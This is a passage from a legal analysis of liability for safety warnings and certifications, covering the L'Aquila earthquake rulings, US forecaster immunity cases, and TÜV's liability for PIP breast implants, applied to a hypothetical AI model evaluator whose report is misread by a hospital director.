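Italian criminal courts can award damages to victims who join the prosecution as civil parties. Some families received provisional payments after the first verdict. When the appeal court overturned most of the convictions, the state asked families to return about €7.8 million, Blitz Quotidiano reported in *L'Aquila, Protezione Civile a terremotati*. The Prime Minister's office remained liable for failing to supervise De Bernardinis, but only to relatives of people whose deaths the courts had linked to his words.

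Separate lawsuits dealt with the buildings. In October 2022 a civil court in L'Aquila ruled on the collapse in via Campo di Fossa, which had killed more than 20 people. Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, giudice taglia risarcimento* gives the judge's division of the blame:

| Who was at fault | Share |
|---|---|
| The builder | 40% |
| The Ministry of Infrastructure | 15% |
| The Ministry of the Interior | 15% |
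| The victims, for staying indoors after the two tremors | 30% |

The judge dismissed the claims against the city. According to L'Indipendente's *L'Aquila, il Comune chiede i soldi indietro ai familiari di 27 vittime* (2023), the city then asked the families to pay its legal costs.

The decision to blame the victims caused an outcry. Maria Grazia Piccinini, a lawyer whose 25-year-old daughter Ilaria Rambaldi died in the building, said the young people had gone to bed because they had heard that more small tremors meant more energy released. "The truth is that they were reassured," she said (VelvetMag 2022, in Italian). Ten years earlier, Billi had listed Rambaldi among the people whose deaths the reassurance had caused.

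The 30% reduction is hard to defend for anyone who stayed inside because an official told them there was no danger. Relying on the government's disaster agency is not careless, even if the agency is wrong. The reduction makes more sense for someone who knew of the danger and ignored it, but then the court would have to examine each victim separately, as the criminal judges did.

Families who sued the government over the reassurance itself did worse. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* reported in July 2024 that an appeal court had refused compensation to the families of students who died. There were seven students, and the court upheld a 2022 ruling in favour of the Prime Minister's office, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake*. The judges found no certain evidence that official reassurance had influenced the students, and blamed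 their deaths on their own "incautious conduct". The families also had to pay almost €14,000 in costs. L'Unione Sarda expected the families to appeal to the Court of Cassation.

It may be especially hard to prove that a reassuring statement contributed to the death of a student living away from home. The parents were often in another town and could not describe what the student watched on television that week or did after each tremor. A rule that depends on such evidence makes compensation depend partly on whether anyone was there to see what the victim did.

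A public fund could avoid this problem, because it could pay relatives regardless of what each victim had heard. Fina (2022), in *Disposizioni in favore dei familiari delle persone decedute*, proposed a law in the Italian Senate to provide for relatives of people who died in this earthquake and those of 2016 and 2017.

### A hospital director who read the report

The example evaluator reported that a model gave no material help in attacking hospital networks. Suppose that whenever security staff at one hospital saw a suspicious login, they disconnected the intensive care systems from the internet until the following morning. The director read the report, decided the danger was over, and ended the practice. Three weeks later the staff noticed a suspicious login and left the systems connected. That night, attackers using the model shut the systems down, and a patient died.

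The questions from L'Aquila carry over closely, but the hospital has better records than a family does:

| Question | Evidence in L'Aquila | Evidence at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Did they already take the precaution? | Relatives described a habit of going outdoors | Logs show that staff disconnected the systems after earlier alerts |
| Did they receive the message and find it reassuring? | Relatives remembered the victim's reaction to the interview | The director quoted the report in an email |
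| Did they drop the precaution because of it? | The victim stayed in bed after the last two tremors | The director's order gives the report as the reason |
| Would the precaution have prevented the death? | The victim would have had to be outdoors at 3:32 | The systems would have had to be offline during the attack |

If the records support all four answers, the evaluator's report was a cause of the death. The director's free choice would not break the connection, just as the victims' choices did not in L'Aquila. It also would not matter that the patient had never heard of the report. Billi blamed the reassurance for the death of a boy who was not yet two, and adults must have made the decision for him.

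The claim would fail if the facts were slightly different. The director might have planned to end the practice anyway because it annoyed the doctors, and cited the report only as an excuse. The attackers might have entered the network a month earlier and set their software to run without an internet connection. They might also have used ordinary hacking tools and no AI. In that case, the evaluator would be no more liable than the doctor in Lord Hoffmann's mountaineering example, because it had reported only on one model.

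A court could also ask whether the director had acted sensibly. Residents of L'Aquila had no seismologists of their own, but a hospital has security staff who should know that a reassuring test of one model does not remove the threat from other tools. If the director ignored their objections, the hospital would bear much of the blame.

The result would be different again if the director had never seen the report and had relied on the developer's spokesman, who told a journalist that "independent experts have found no danger to hospitals". The spokesman would then be in De Bernardinis's position and the evaluator in the six scientists' position, so on the appeal court's reasoning the evaluator would not be responsible for the exaggeration. But a published report would still count as the evaluator's own public statement, so it would have to meet the standard of clarity for anyone who did read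 it.

To win, the patient's family would have to prove causation and also show that the evaluator owed the patient a duty of care and was careless. An evaluator can make causation much harder to prove by telling hospitals plainly not to relax any existing protection because of its report.

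## Should public forecasters be immune: weather, flood and volcano warnings

Italy's government was held liable to some families for what De Bernardinis said. An American family in the same position would usually get nothing from the federal government, even if the family could prove that a federal forecaster had been careless. American law protects many government decisions from lawsuits, and courts have defined the limits of that protection in cases about storms, lighthouses and aircraft.

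### The discretionary function exception

Before 1946, people generally couldn't sue the US government when its employees carelessly injured them. They had to ask Congress for a private law to compensate them. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 let them sue the government roughly as they would sue a private employer, with several exceptions. The broadest, the discretionary function exception, bars any claim based on a choice that the law leaves to an agency or its staff, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused", so a court that applies it doesn't have to decide whether anyone was careless.

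The U.S. Supreme Court's *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) sets out a test with two steps:

1. Did the employee have a choice? If a statute, regulation or agency policy specifically told the employee what to do, the exception does not apply.
2. Was it the kind of choice that Congress meant to protect? The exception covers only choices based on public policy, such as how to divide a limited budget.

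Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from a vaccine he swallowed at two months old and became almost completely paralysed. His family said that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the safety data that the law required. If that was true, the officials had no choice to make, so the Court let the claim go ahead. The family also said that the vaccine did not meet the safety standards. If the officials had checked and wrongly concluded that it did, the exception might still protect them, depending on whether the rules left room for policy choices.

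The Court contrasted this with *Varig Airlines* (1984), in which victims of aircraft accidents sued the Federal Aviation Administration for certifying planes it had not fully inspected. The agency had chosen to spot-check manufacturers because it lacked the staff to inspect everything. The exception protected that choice and the inspectors' decisions about how far to trust each manufacturer.

### The lighthouse that went dark

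On the night of 30 September 1951, the tug *Navajo* was towing a barge of fertiliser through the Gulf of Mexico. Shortly after midnight the tug ran aground on an island where the Coast Guard's automatic light had failed. Seawater did about $63,000 of damage to the cargo.

In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court rejected, by five votes to four, the government's argument that nobody could sue over a uniquely governmental activity such as running a lighthouse. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Coast Guard did not have to provide a light, but once it had provided one and led sailors to rely on it, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working, to notice if it failed, and to repair it or warn people.

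The government never paid anything in *Indian Towing Company v. United States*, although the case is famous as a government defeat. The Supreme Court had decided only that the claim could go to trial. Judge Christenberry (1959) then found that the Coast Guard had checked the light three weeks before the accident and that it had worked normally. The part that failed had an expected life of 20 to 60 years, and nobody told the Coast Guard that the light was out until almost two days after the accident. The tug's captain had no tide tables and a broken depth finder, and he had kept going at the same speed after losing track of his position.

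The owners appealed and lost. Judge Hutcheson (1960), in *Indian Towing Co., Inc. v. United States*, thought they were trying to make the government an insurer that had to pay whenever the light failed. A public body without immunity can therefore still win by showing that it was careful, although doing so took more than eight years in this case.

### The storm on Georges Bank

Georges Bank is a fishing ground more than 100 miles off Massachusetts. In 1980 the government had a buoy there that measured wind, waves and temperature every hour and sent the readings to the National Weather Service by satellite. Its wind readings failed in May, and a ship hit it that summer. A repair in August lasted only a few weeks. The wind readings then became erratic, and the government stopped passing them on to forecasters.

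The government had two possible replacement buoys, but both broke loose and drifted away. It recovered one, which would not be ready until January 1981, and decided not to attempt another repair before then. *Risking the Wind*, a magazine article about the case (Kohn, 1987), reports that the head of the Boston weather office, Rodney Winslow, wrote a series of increasingly urgent memos asking for the buoy to be fixed.

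On 21 November 1980 two lobster boats, the *Fairwind* and the *Sea Fever*, left port after hearing a good forecast. At 10:39 that night the Weather Service was still predicting winds of 15 to 25 knots for Saturday. It issued its first gale warning at about 5 a.m., when the boats were already in the gale. The wind was blowing from the direction of home, so they could not turn back. By 11 a.m. the captain of the *Sea Fever* estimated the wind at 70 to 80 knots, while the latest forecast was for 40 to 50.

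The *Fairwind* capsized and sank, killing three of its four crew. The fourth survived after almost two days on a life raft. A wave threw Gary Brown off the *Sea Fever*, and he drowned. The families of three of the four dead men sued the government, and Brown's widow, Honour, was the first named claimant.

#### The families win

Judge Tauro (1984), in *Brown v. United States*, ruled for the families after a seven-day trial. He considered the government careless for leaving the buoy unrepaired through the autumn just because a replacement was due in January, though he accepted that a wrong forecast is not evidence of carelessness. The manager responsible admitted that he had not asked whether anyone was available to fix the buoy. The Weather Service had also encouraged fishermen to use its forecasts without telling them it had lost its wind readings from Georges Bank.

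The families' expert reconstructed the storm from the records, a method known as hindcasting, to prove causation. He concluded that forecasters had placed the storm's centre 90 to 150 miles from its true position, and that with the buoy's wind readings they could have issued a storm warning at 10:39 p.m. The captain of the *Sea Fever* testified that he would have turned around if he had heard one by 11 p.m.

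Tauro also held that the discretionary function exception did not apply. He reasoned that setting up a forecasting system might involve policy, but maintaining it did not. He awarded the families more than $1.25 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sea Fever Corporation v. United States of America* (1986).

#### The appeal court reverses

In May 1986 three appeal judges unanimously overturned the award. Judge Aldrich (1986), in *Honour Brown, et al. v. United States of America*, assumed for the sake of argument that failing to repair the buoy was unreasonable, but still ruled for the government.

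Aldrich objected that Tauro's reasoning "proves too much", because the government offers every service for somebody's benefit, and those people come to rely on it. If that were enough to create a duty of care, the exception would protect the government only against people who had never used the service.

Aldrich added that the government may choose how much of a service to provide. In an earlier case, a boat hit a sunken wreck that the Coast Guard had marked with a buoy standing only 3½ feet above the water. A 15-foot marker would have been easier to see, but the court refused to decide which one the Coast Guard should buy. Aldrich feared that if the families won, the next claimant's expert would say that a proper forecast needed more buoys, better computers or a larger staff.

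In the lighthouse case, the government had told sailors in its official list that there was a light on the island. But the Weather Service had not claimed to have current wind readings from Georges Bank, and it had not created the danger, which came from the storm.

Tauro had tried to limit the duty to sailors who relied especially on the forecasts. Aldrich saw no reason for that limit, since amateur sailors also listen to forecasts and may need warnings more than professionals do.

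The third judge, Pettine, agreed with the result for a narrower reason. He thought that once people rely on a particular part of a service, the government must take care to keep that part working. But the fishermen had relied on the forecast, not the buoy. A forecast combines many sources, so a court cannot easily say which ones the government must maintain. On Pettine's reasoning, a captain would have a much better claim if the radio had broadcast an old buoy reading as if it were current.

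The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1987.

#### Whether the buoy mattered

The families might have lost even without the exception. The government's lawyer told Kohn that winds near the buoy had stayed normal until 7 a.m. on Saturday, long after the boats could have turned back. A report of normal wind would probably not have revealed the storm, and the families' lawyer could not explain exactly how it would have. Even the captain of the *Sea Fever* said that the buoys "wouldn't have prevented anything". The appeal court did not have to decide this question because the exception applied.

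### Turbulence, and where the line falls

In March 2003 a small plane crashed in southern Georgia, killing both pilots. The owner and insurers blamed severe clear air turbulence, which is rough air without visible clouds. The Weather Service had not forecast any. Its instructions were that it "will" alert pilots when severe turbulence is happening or expected.

The Eleventh Circuit's *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States of America* (2009) held that the exception protects forecasters' decisions about whether turbulence is severe, because those decisions require judgement. Once forecasters decide that turbulence is severe, they must send an alert, and the exception does not protect a failure to do so. The insurers lost because the forecasters had never decided that the turbulence was severe and so had no duty to send an alert.

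The court treated the forecast as a policy choice because forecasting involves budgets and the danger of warning too often. The government's brief to the Supreme Court in *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States* (Kagan, West and colleagues, 2009) describes a "don't overwarn" policy, under which the Weather Service tries to detect as much severe weather as possible with as few false alarms as possible.

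This part of the ruling is not very convincing. How many false alarms to accept is a policy question, but an agency can set one answer for all its forecasters. A meteorologist who decides from the data whether turbulence is moderate or severe is making a scientific judgement. Yet courts ask only whether a decision is "susceptible to policy analysis", and they presume that policy was involved if the decision leaves room for discretion. The exception can therefore protect an official who never thought about policy.

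American law now protects the government from liability for its decisions about whether to offer a forecast, how much to spend on it, and what the data mean. The government can still be liable for skipping a step that the rules require or failing to maintain equipment that the public uses directly, and sometimes for failing to pass on information. In a 1967 case that Tauro describes, an air traffic controller did not tell an approaching plane that visibility had dropped from a mile to three quarters of a mile. The plane crashed, and the government was liable.

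*Brown* is a close case because repairing a buoy looks much more like repairing a lighthouse than like interpreting a weather map. The government won because sailors never used the buoy directly.

### Other countries

#### Japan

Mount Ontake erupted on 27 September 2014, while many hikers were near the summit. The eruption killed 58 people and left five missing (Taghizadeh 2026, *Japan gedenkt der Opfer des Ontake-Vulkanausbruchs vor 12 Jahren*). Japan's weather agency, which forecasts eruptions and sets the alert level, had recorded an increase in volcanic earthquakes but left the alert at level 1, the lowest.

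Injured hikers and relatives of the dead sued the state, arguing that the agency's own criteria required it to raise the alert to level 2 and issue a warning for the area around the crater. They also sued Nagano prefecture, which had broken seismometers on the mountain. They asked for ¥30 million for each death and ¥3 million for each injured person, according to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan.

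A lower court found in 2022 that the agency had acted unlawfully, but it dismissed the claim because a higher alert might not have kept the hikers away in time. On 21 October 2024 the Tokyo High Court also ruled against the families, but it found that the agency had acted lawfully. Japan's Ministry of Justice's *国家賠償請求控訴事件* (2024), a summary of the ruling, explains that a decision on the alert level is unlawful only if it is markedly unreasonable given what volcanologists knew at the time, the purpose of the law and the nature of the agency's work. The judges concluded that staying at level 1 was not markedly unreasonable.

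This standard is lenient, but it still required the Japanese judges to consider what the agency knew and whether its decision was defensible. An American court could have dismissed the case on grounds of immunity without considering either question.

#### New Zealand

Whakaari, an island in New Zealand, erupted in December 2019 with 47 people on it, most of them tourists, and 22 died. The workplace safety regulator prosecuted GNS Science, the government-owned institute that monitors the country's volcanoes. It also charged the national emergency management agency, but a judge dismissed that charge in 2022.

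GNS pleaded guilty to one charge, and in 2024 a judge fined it NZ$54,000. As an employer, it had failed to consult about safety with the helicopter operators who flew its own staff to the island. The conviction therefore doesn't show whether GNS had judged the volcano correctly.

#### Chile

After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in February 2010, the Chilean navy's oceanographic service issued a tsunami alert and then cancelled it while waves were still reaching the coast. The national emergency office did not order an evacuation. The tsunami killed more than 150 people.

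Prosecutors charged people from both groups, including naval officers, the head of the emergency office and a deputy interior minister. In 2016 a court suspended the case on conditions that included payments to victims' families, so no judge decided who was guilty.

#### Spain

The floods of 29 October 2024 killed more than 220 people in the province of Valencia. Spain's weather agency had issued its highest warning for rain that morning. The regional government, which was responsible for alerting residents by phone, sent its message at 8:11 p.m., when many streets were already under water.

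In March 2025 the judge leading the Valencia investigation named the former regional minister in charge of emergencies and her deputy as suspects. The judge refused requests to investigate the forecasters. Prosecutors in L'Aquila had charged scientists alongside an official, but the Valencia investigation has concentrated on what officials told the public and when.

Forecasters have faced legal proceedings in three of these four countries, but none of the cases ended in punishment for a wrong forecast.

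### Private forecasters

Private weather companies aren't protected by the discretionary function exception, but they have seldom needed it. In *Brandt v. Weather Channel* (1999), the claimant argued that a man died on a fishing trip because he had relied on a television forecast. A federal court in Florida dismissed the case because a broadcaster owes its viewers no duty of care to forecast the weather correctly.

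A shipping company that pays for its own forecasts has a stronger claim because the forecaster knows who will use them and why. The company could also sue under the contract, with damages limited by any cap the contract sets.

### The case for immunity, and the case against

If courts held a public weather service liable, taxpayers would pay the damages, and the money might come out of the budget for weather buoys. Aldrich wrote that forecasts often fail, and that if even a small share of the people harmed could find a persuasive expert witness, the cost to the public would be "both unlimited and intolerable".

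Liability could also lead agencies to provide fewer warnings. Suppose the Coast Guard needs three buoys to mark a hazard properly but can afford only one. If it might have to pay damages because one was not enough, its safest legal course would be to put out none, since nobody could sue over that. Sailors would then lose a useful warning.

Forecasters who feared lawsuits over missed dangers would probably warn too often, as evaluators would. Fishermen, for example, would lose a day's catch each time they obeyed a false alarm, and many would start ignoring the warnings.

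Critics can answer that ordinary negligence law already protects a careful forecaster. The Coast Guard won the lighthouse case without immunity. In a 1972 case about another lost fishing boat, a court held that the Weather Service owed a duty of care but had not broken it. The government lost a case over an unpredicted storm in 1982 and settled it on appeal, but successful claims did not become common.

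However, Aldrich was right to worry about experts. In *Brown*, a judge without scientific training had to choose between the families' expert and a respected meteorologist who disagreed with him. The families' expert had reconstructed the storm after its path was known, and hindsight makes that choice unreliable.

Immunity also makes the wrong people bear the loss. The award in *Brown* would have cost each American about half a cent, and it would have replaced the support that Honour Brown and her baby daughter had lost. Brown did get a settlement from the boat's owner, but after some disasters there is nobody else to sue, or nobody else with enough money to pay.

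Immunity may also keep mistakes hidden. The families' lawyer got Winslow's memos because the lawsuit let him demand documents. If a court had dismissed the claim at the start, the public might never have learned that the government's own forecasters had been asking for the buoy to be fixed.

Lawsuits aren't the only way to learn from a failure, though. Kohn reports that the Weather Service began holding regular meetings with fishermen in March 1981, four months after the storm and three years before the trial. A weather official admitted that the meetings began because of what had happened on Georges Bank.

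On balance, public forecasters should have protection for their spending decisions and their honest scientific judgements. The case for protection is much weaker when an agency knows that an important instrument is broken and doesn't tell the people who rely on it. Aldrich thought it reasonable for the government not to report changes in its forecasting system, because reporting them would invite scrutiny in court. But adding "no wind data from Georges Bank" to a forecast would have taken almost no effort and let each captain decide how much to trust the forecast.

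A government that wants to keep full immunity could deal with the other objections separately. It could pay bereaved families from a public fund regardless of fault, and have an independent body investigate each serious failure and publish its findings. Japan's approach is another possibility, because it leaves forecasters room for error but makes the state explain its decision in court.

### If the example evaluator were a federal institute

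Suppose that the example evaluator is part of the US government. It makes the same mistake, and attackers use the model to shut down the hospitals. Whether the exception blocks a lawsuit by the dead patient's family would depend on what went wrong:

| What the institute did | Closest American case | Would the exception block the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| It tested the model for four weeks because it had no staff for a longer test | Spot checks on aircraft | Yes |
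| It saw mixed results and judged that the model's help was not "material" | The turbulence forecast | Yes |
| It skipped a test that its own rules required | The polio vaccine | No |
| It found a danger but did not send hospitals an alert that its rules required | The turbulence alert, if forecasters had found severe turbulence | No |
| It ran a public warning page for hospitals and did not notice that the page had stopped updating | The lighthouse | Probably not |

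If the exception did not apply, the family would still have to prove duty, breach and causation to win, as they would against a private evaluator.

The investors would face a second obstacle because the Federal Tort Claims Act bars claims that arise from misrepresentation. Courts have applied that bar to financial losses caused entirely by a careless government statement. The hospitals' claim for lost income could fail for the same reason.

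The line between choices and required steps gives public evaluators a reason to keep their rules vague, although precise rules would probably make their work better. An institute that writes "test every safeguard with at least 200 requests" in its manual can face a lawsuit if its staff send only 50, but it would be much safer if it had written "test safeguards as appropriate." Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring public institutes to publish specific testing rules.

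These results apply only in the United States. Britain has no equivalent statutory exception, so a claim against the UK AI Security Institute would depend mainly on whether the institute owed the claimant a duty of care.

### If the evaluator were private but licensed

A government licence would not make the example evaluator a government agency. The Federal Tort Claims Act covers the work of federal employees, and courts don't normally hold the government liable for an independent contractor's mistakes. A licensed private evaluator would therefore need its own immunity. Only some of the arguments for protecting public forecasters would support that immunity.

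The argument about public money mostly doesn't apply to private evaluators. If a court decides that one should have hired more testers, it isn't changing a budget that Congress approved. A private evaluator can also raise its fee or turn down risky work, which a weather service can't do.

The argument about excessive warnings applies equally to private evaluators. Liability may be more likely to drive private evaluators away, because a company can close while a public agency usually has to keep operating. But a public agency answers to elected politicians, who can question and replace its managers. A private evaluator has no comparable supervision unless its licensing law provides it.

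A licensed evaluator therefore has a reasonable claim to some protection, but not to more than the government gets. The FRONTIER Act's proposed immunity would give IVOs more protection than the government for catastrophic losses, because it would cover an IVO that carelessly skipped a required test. A narrower law could protect an evaluator's honest judgement about what its results mean, but leave the evaluator liable for skipping required tests, misreporting results or failing to send a required warning.

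## When people are injured: claims against safety certifiers

People injured by a certified product, such as a faulty breast implant or a badly built aircraft, have usually never read the certificate. An investor who had not read it would lose for not having relied on it, but courts have often been more generous when someone is injured or killed. The victim still has to show that the certifier was careless, which is difficult when the manufacturer was hiding the danger.

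### Industrial silicone in certified implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world. Before it could sell them in the EU, a notified body had to approve its quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking the implants. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which approved the system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also certified the design.

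The certified design used a medical gel from the American supplier NuSil. But from October 2002, PIP filled many implants with a cheaper gel that contained industrial silicone, according to the criminal investigation described in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. Staff deleted purchases of this gel from the company's computer records. When they knew inspectors were coming, they switched production to the approved gel and hid the other gel.

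The French health products agency discovered the fraud when it inspected PIP in March 2010. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early, so health authorities in several countries advised women to have them removed. PIP went into liquidation two weeks after the inspection, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later received a four-year prison sentence for fraud. The women could recover little from the bankrupt company, and thousands of them sued TÜV.

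TÜV had inspected PIP about once a year, always announcing its visits, and had never tested an implant. In *PIP breast implants* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that its job was to certify PIP's quality system and that PIP deceived it along with everyone else. French criminal courts agreed that TÜV was a victim of the fraud. This did not settle whether TÜV had been careless, since a careless inspector can also be a victim of fraud.

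### What the EU court decided

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000 and any future losses, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that PIP was not using the approved gel. Her case reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which asked the EU Court of Justice what European law required of a notified body.

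The EU court answered in February 2017. As Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Defective medical devices*, explain, it made four main points:

- A notified body's work is meant to protect the people who end up with the device.
- A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records.
- If there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to deal with it.
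- National law decides whether an injured person can sue.

Palmer and Campbell call the part of the ruling about inspections "somewhat circular", and Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* (2017), a law firm's commentary, makes a similar criticism. A certifier must make a surprise visit only if it has evidence of a problem, but a surprise visit may be the only way to get that evidence. The ruling therefore left national courts to decide what a certifier should notice during its ordinary work.

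### Germany: no reason for suspicion

Schmitt lost in June 2017. In *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), the German federal court, the Bundesgerichtshof, noted that TÜV had made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2006. The judges held that this was enough because nothing before December 2008 had given TÜV a reason to do more.

Schmitt's lawyers pointed to several possible warning signs. One was an American warning from 2001, but it concerned implants filled with salt water, and TÜV did not hear of it until 2011. Another was a British report, which discussed alternative fillings such as soya oil and did not question PIP's reliability. The lawyers also argued that silicone implants were so dangerous, and the gel so easy to swap, that TÜV should always have been suspicious. The judges replied that a product's general danger is not evidence that a particular manufacturer is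 breaking the rules.

The lawyers had also filed a French regulator's report on PIP, but had not explained in the lower courts what it showed. The federal court refused to consider it at that late stage.

In 2020 the same court ruled on a claim from a health insurer that had paid for 26 women's operations and wanted about €50,000 back. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen* (2020) rejected the argument that TÜV's contract with PIP protected patients, because PIP had hired TÜV only to get its products onto the market. But German medical device law was meant to protect patients, and the judges held that a notified body could be liable to patients if it broke its duties under that law. They sent the case back to an appeal court in Nuremberg.

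German patients can therefore sue a notified body in principle, but they have not succeeded against TÜV. In November 2023 TÜV announced that a court had dismissed the last German claim, after more than 240 decisions in its favour, and that it had also won in Belgium, Italy and Spain. It exaggerated when it said the German courts had unanimously found that it had done its job properly. When the Nuremberg court first rejected the insurer's claim in 2018, it said that whether TÜV had broken any duties was irrelevant, because TÜV owed the patients none.

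### France: 20,000 implants and no gel

French courts had better evidence, much of it from the criminal investigation. PIP had hidden its purchases of the unapproved gel but had not falsified its records of buying the approved NuSil gel. Those records showed that purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought none, yet it made about 20,000 implants that should have contained it, as many as in the previous three years combined.

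TÜV's auditors told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. They visited PIP's purchasing department during their audit of 24 to 26 November 2004 and in later audits. The French judges concluded that the auditors should have noticed the missing gel and made an unannounced visit. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone only when they expected inspectors, so a surprise visit would have exposed it. Asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would also have confirmed that PIP was using something else.

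TÜV replied that the comparison was harder than it sounded, because PIP bought many raw materials, including seven other NuSil gels, and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much of it the implants needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV also said that until late 2009, PIP's silicone implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers'.

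The complaint about hindsight is partly fair, because everyone at the trial knew which of the many materials to look at. But the gel was the main ingredient, and the figure for purchases was zero. If each implant held 300 grams, 20,000 of them would have needed six tonnes of gel, and old stock could hardly have covered that after two years of falling purchases.

#### Ten years of French rulings

French judges disagreed with each other for almost as long as the German and French courts did.

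| Date | Court | Was TÜV at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | Yes |
| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | No |
| January 2017 | Commercial court, Toulon, in a second group of claims | Yes |
| October 2018 | Highest civil court | Overturned the 2015 ruling and ordered a rehearing |
| January 2021 | Appeal court, Versailles | No |
| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Yes |
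| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | Yes, from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Highest civil court | Yes, but other questions went to an appeal court in Lyon |

In 2018 France's highest court held that TÜV had "an obligation of vigilance" (Hielard and Taix, *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial*, 2018). The Versailles judges still found that TÜV had reacted properly to what it knew (TÜV Rheinland, *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*, 2021). The highest court overturned that judgment in 2023.

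In the Paris case, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) describes large and repeated departures from the approved procedures for sterilising implants and handling complaints. Auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary had recorded these problems but played them down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. They had also grown steadily closer to PIP. The court held the subsidiary liable as well as the notified body.

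#### Which women could claim

A certifier's carelessness can't have caused harm that came before it. The Aix judges had made TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001, although PIP did not start using the industrial gel until late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed the missing purchases in November 2004. The highest court overturned this part of the judgment as contradictory. It also criticised the Paris judges for choosing too late a starting date, September 2006, when the records had shown a shortage well before then.

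On this reasoning, a woman who received PIP implants in December 2008, as Schmitt did, has a much stronger claim against TÜV than one who received them in 2003, whose claim is weak even if her implants contained industrial silicone.

The women also had to prove that they had the model TÜV had certified. The Aix court accepted 13,456 claimants but excluded 6,205 whose documents did not show this, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). The court awarded each accepted claimant a provisional €3,000 for anxiety, a total of about €40 million. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) awarded provisional sums of €3,000 to €6,000.

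These awards covered women whose implants had not ruptured, because French judges treated the fear of a rupture and the resulting medical checks as a loss in itself. Most common law courts would not allow a similar claim from a driver who finds faulty brakes before any crash. Women outside the EU could also claim, because the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, encourages people elsewhere to trust the product.

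Final awards can be much larger. In 2023 the Aix court ordered TÜV to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). If all 13,456 women received that much, TÜV would owe about €223 million.

The 2023 rulings made the finding of fault final in the Aix case but left the Lyon court to decide which losses TÜV's carelessness had caused and how much TÜV should pay. Lyon's judgments could face another appeal, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite rulings from January and June 2024 in which the highest court kept to its position, holding that a certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have revealed the defect.

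### When a certifier must look behind the papers

German and French judges applied the same EU ruling to TÜV, and its November 2004 visit appears in both sets of cases. The German judges looked for an outside event that should have made TÜV suspicious and found none, while the French judges looked at the records already available to TÜV. They disagreed mostly about evidence, though the two countries' liability rules also differ.

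The French approach is more convincing. A certifier that only had to act on warnings from outside could protect itself by reading its own files carelessly. Taken together, the rulings suggest a duty that grows in stages:

1. With no sign of trouble, a certifier may announce its visits and check a sample of the records.
2. It must read those records with enough care to notice an obvious inconsistency.
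3. If something suggests that the product may not meet the standard, the certifier must find out whether it does, using a method that the manufacturer can't easily defeat.

Another announced visit would not have satisfied the third stage at PIP, because announced visits were what the fraud was designed to survive.

It is hard to say how closely the warning sign must relate to the hidden fault. TÜV argued that sterilisation problems are not evidence of which gel is in an implant, and that PIP had corrected each problem. Every factory has some faults, and a rule requiring a surprise visit for each one would be unworkable. But a company that repeatedly ignores one approved procedure may be ignoring others. The Paris appeal judges also thought that inspectors who arrived unannounced, for whatever reason, would have seen the drums of industrial gel.

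EU law now requires certifiers to make surprise visits, which it once left to their judgement. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits at least every three years, and more often for high-risk products, but this was not binding. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of devices. For the highest-risk devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the manufacturer has bought enough material for the number of devices it has made.

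The check on materials would have caught PIP in 2004. But a manufacturer that began a fraud the day after a surprise visit might not get another for almost five years, and PIP's fraud lasted just over seven years.

### American and English cases on physical harm

#### Section 324A

In the United States, many claims of this kind depend on section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. It applies to someone who provides a service to another person, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third parties. If the provider is careless and a third party suffers physical harm, the provider can be liable in any of three situations:

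- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The provider had taken over a duty that its client owed to the third party.
- The harm happened because the client or the third party relied on the service.

Suppose a building's owner hires a firm to inspect the lift, and the firm misses a worn cable. A visitor hurt in the lift could use the second route if the owner had handed all safety checks to the firm. She could use the third if the owner kept the lift running because of the firm's report. She doesn't need to have heard of the firm, because the owner's reliance is enough.

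The first route is narrow because courts usually ask whether the provider made the risk greater than it would have been with no inspection. A firm that merely failed to spot the worn cable did not increase the risk, so it would usually not be liable on this ground.

#### A magazine's seal of approval

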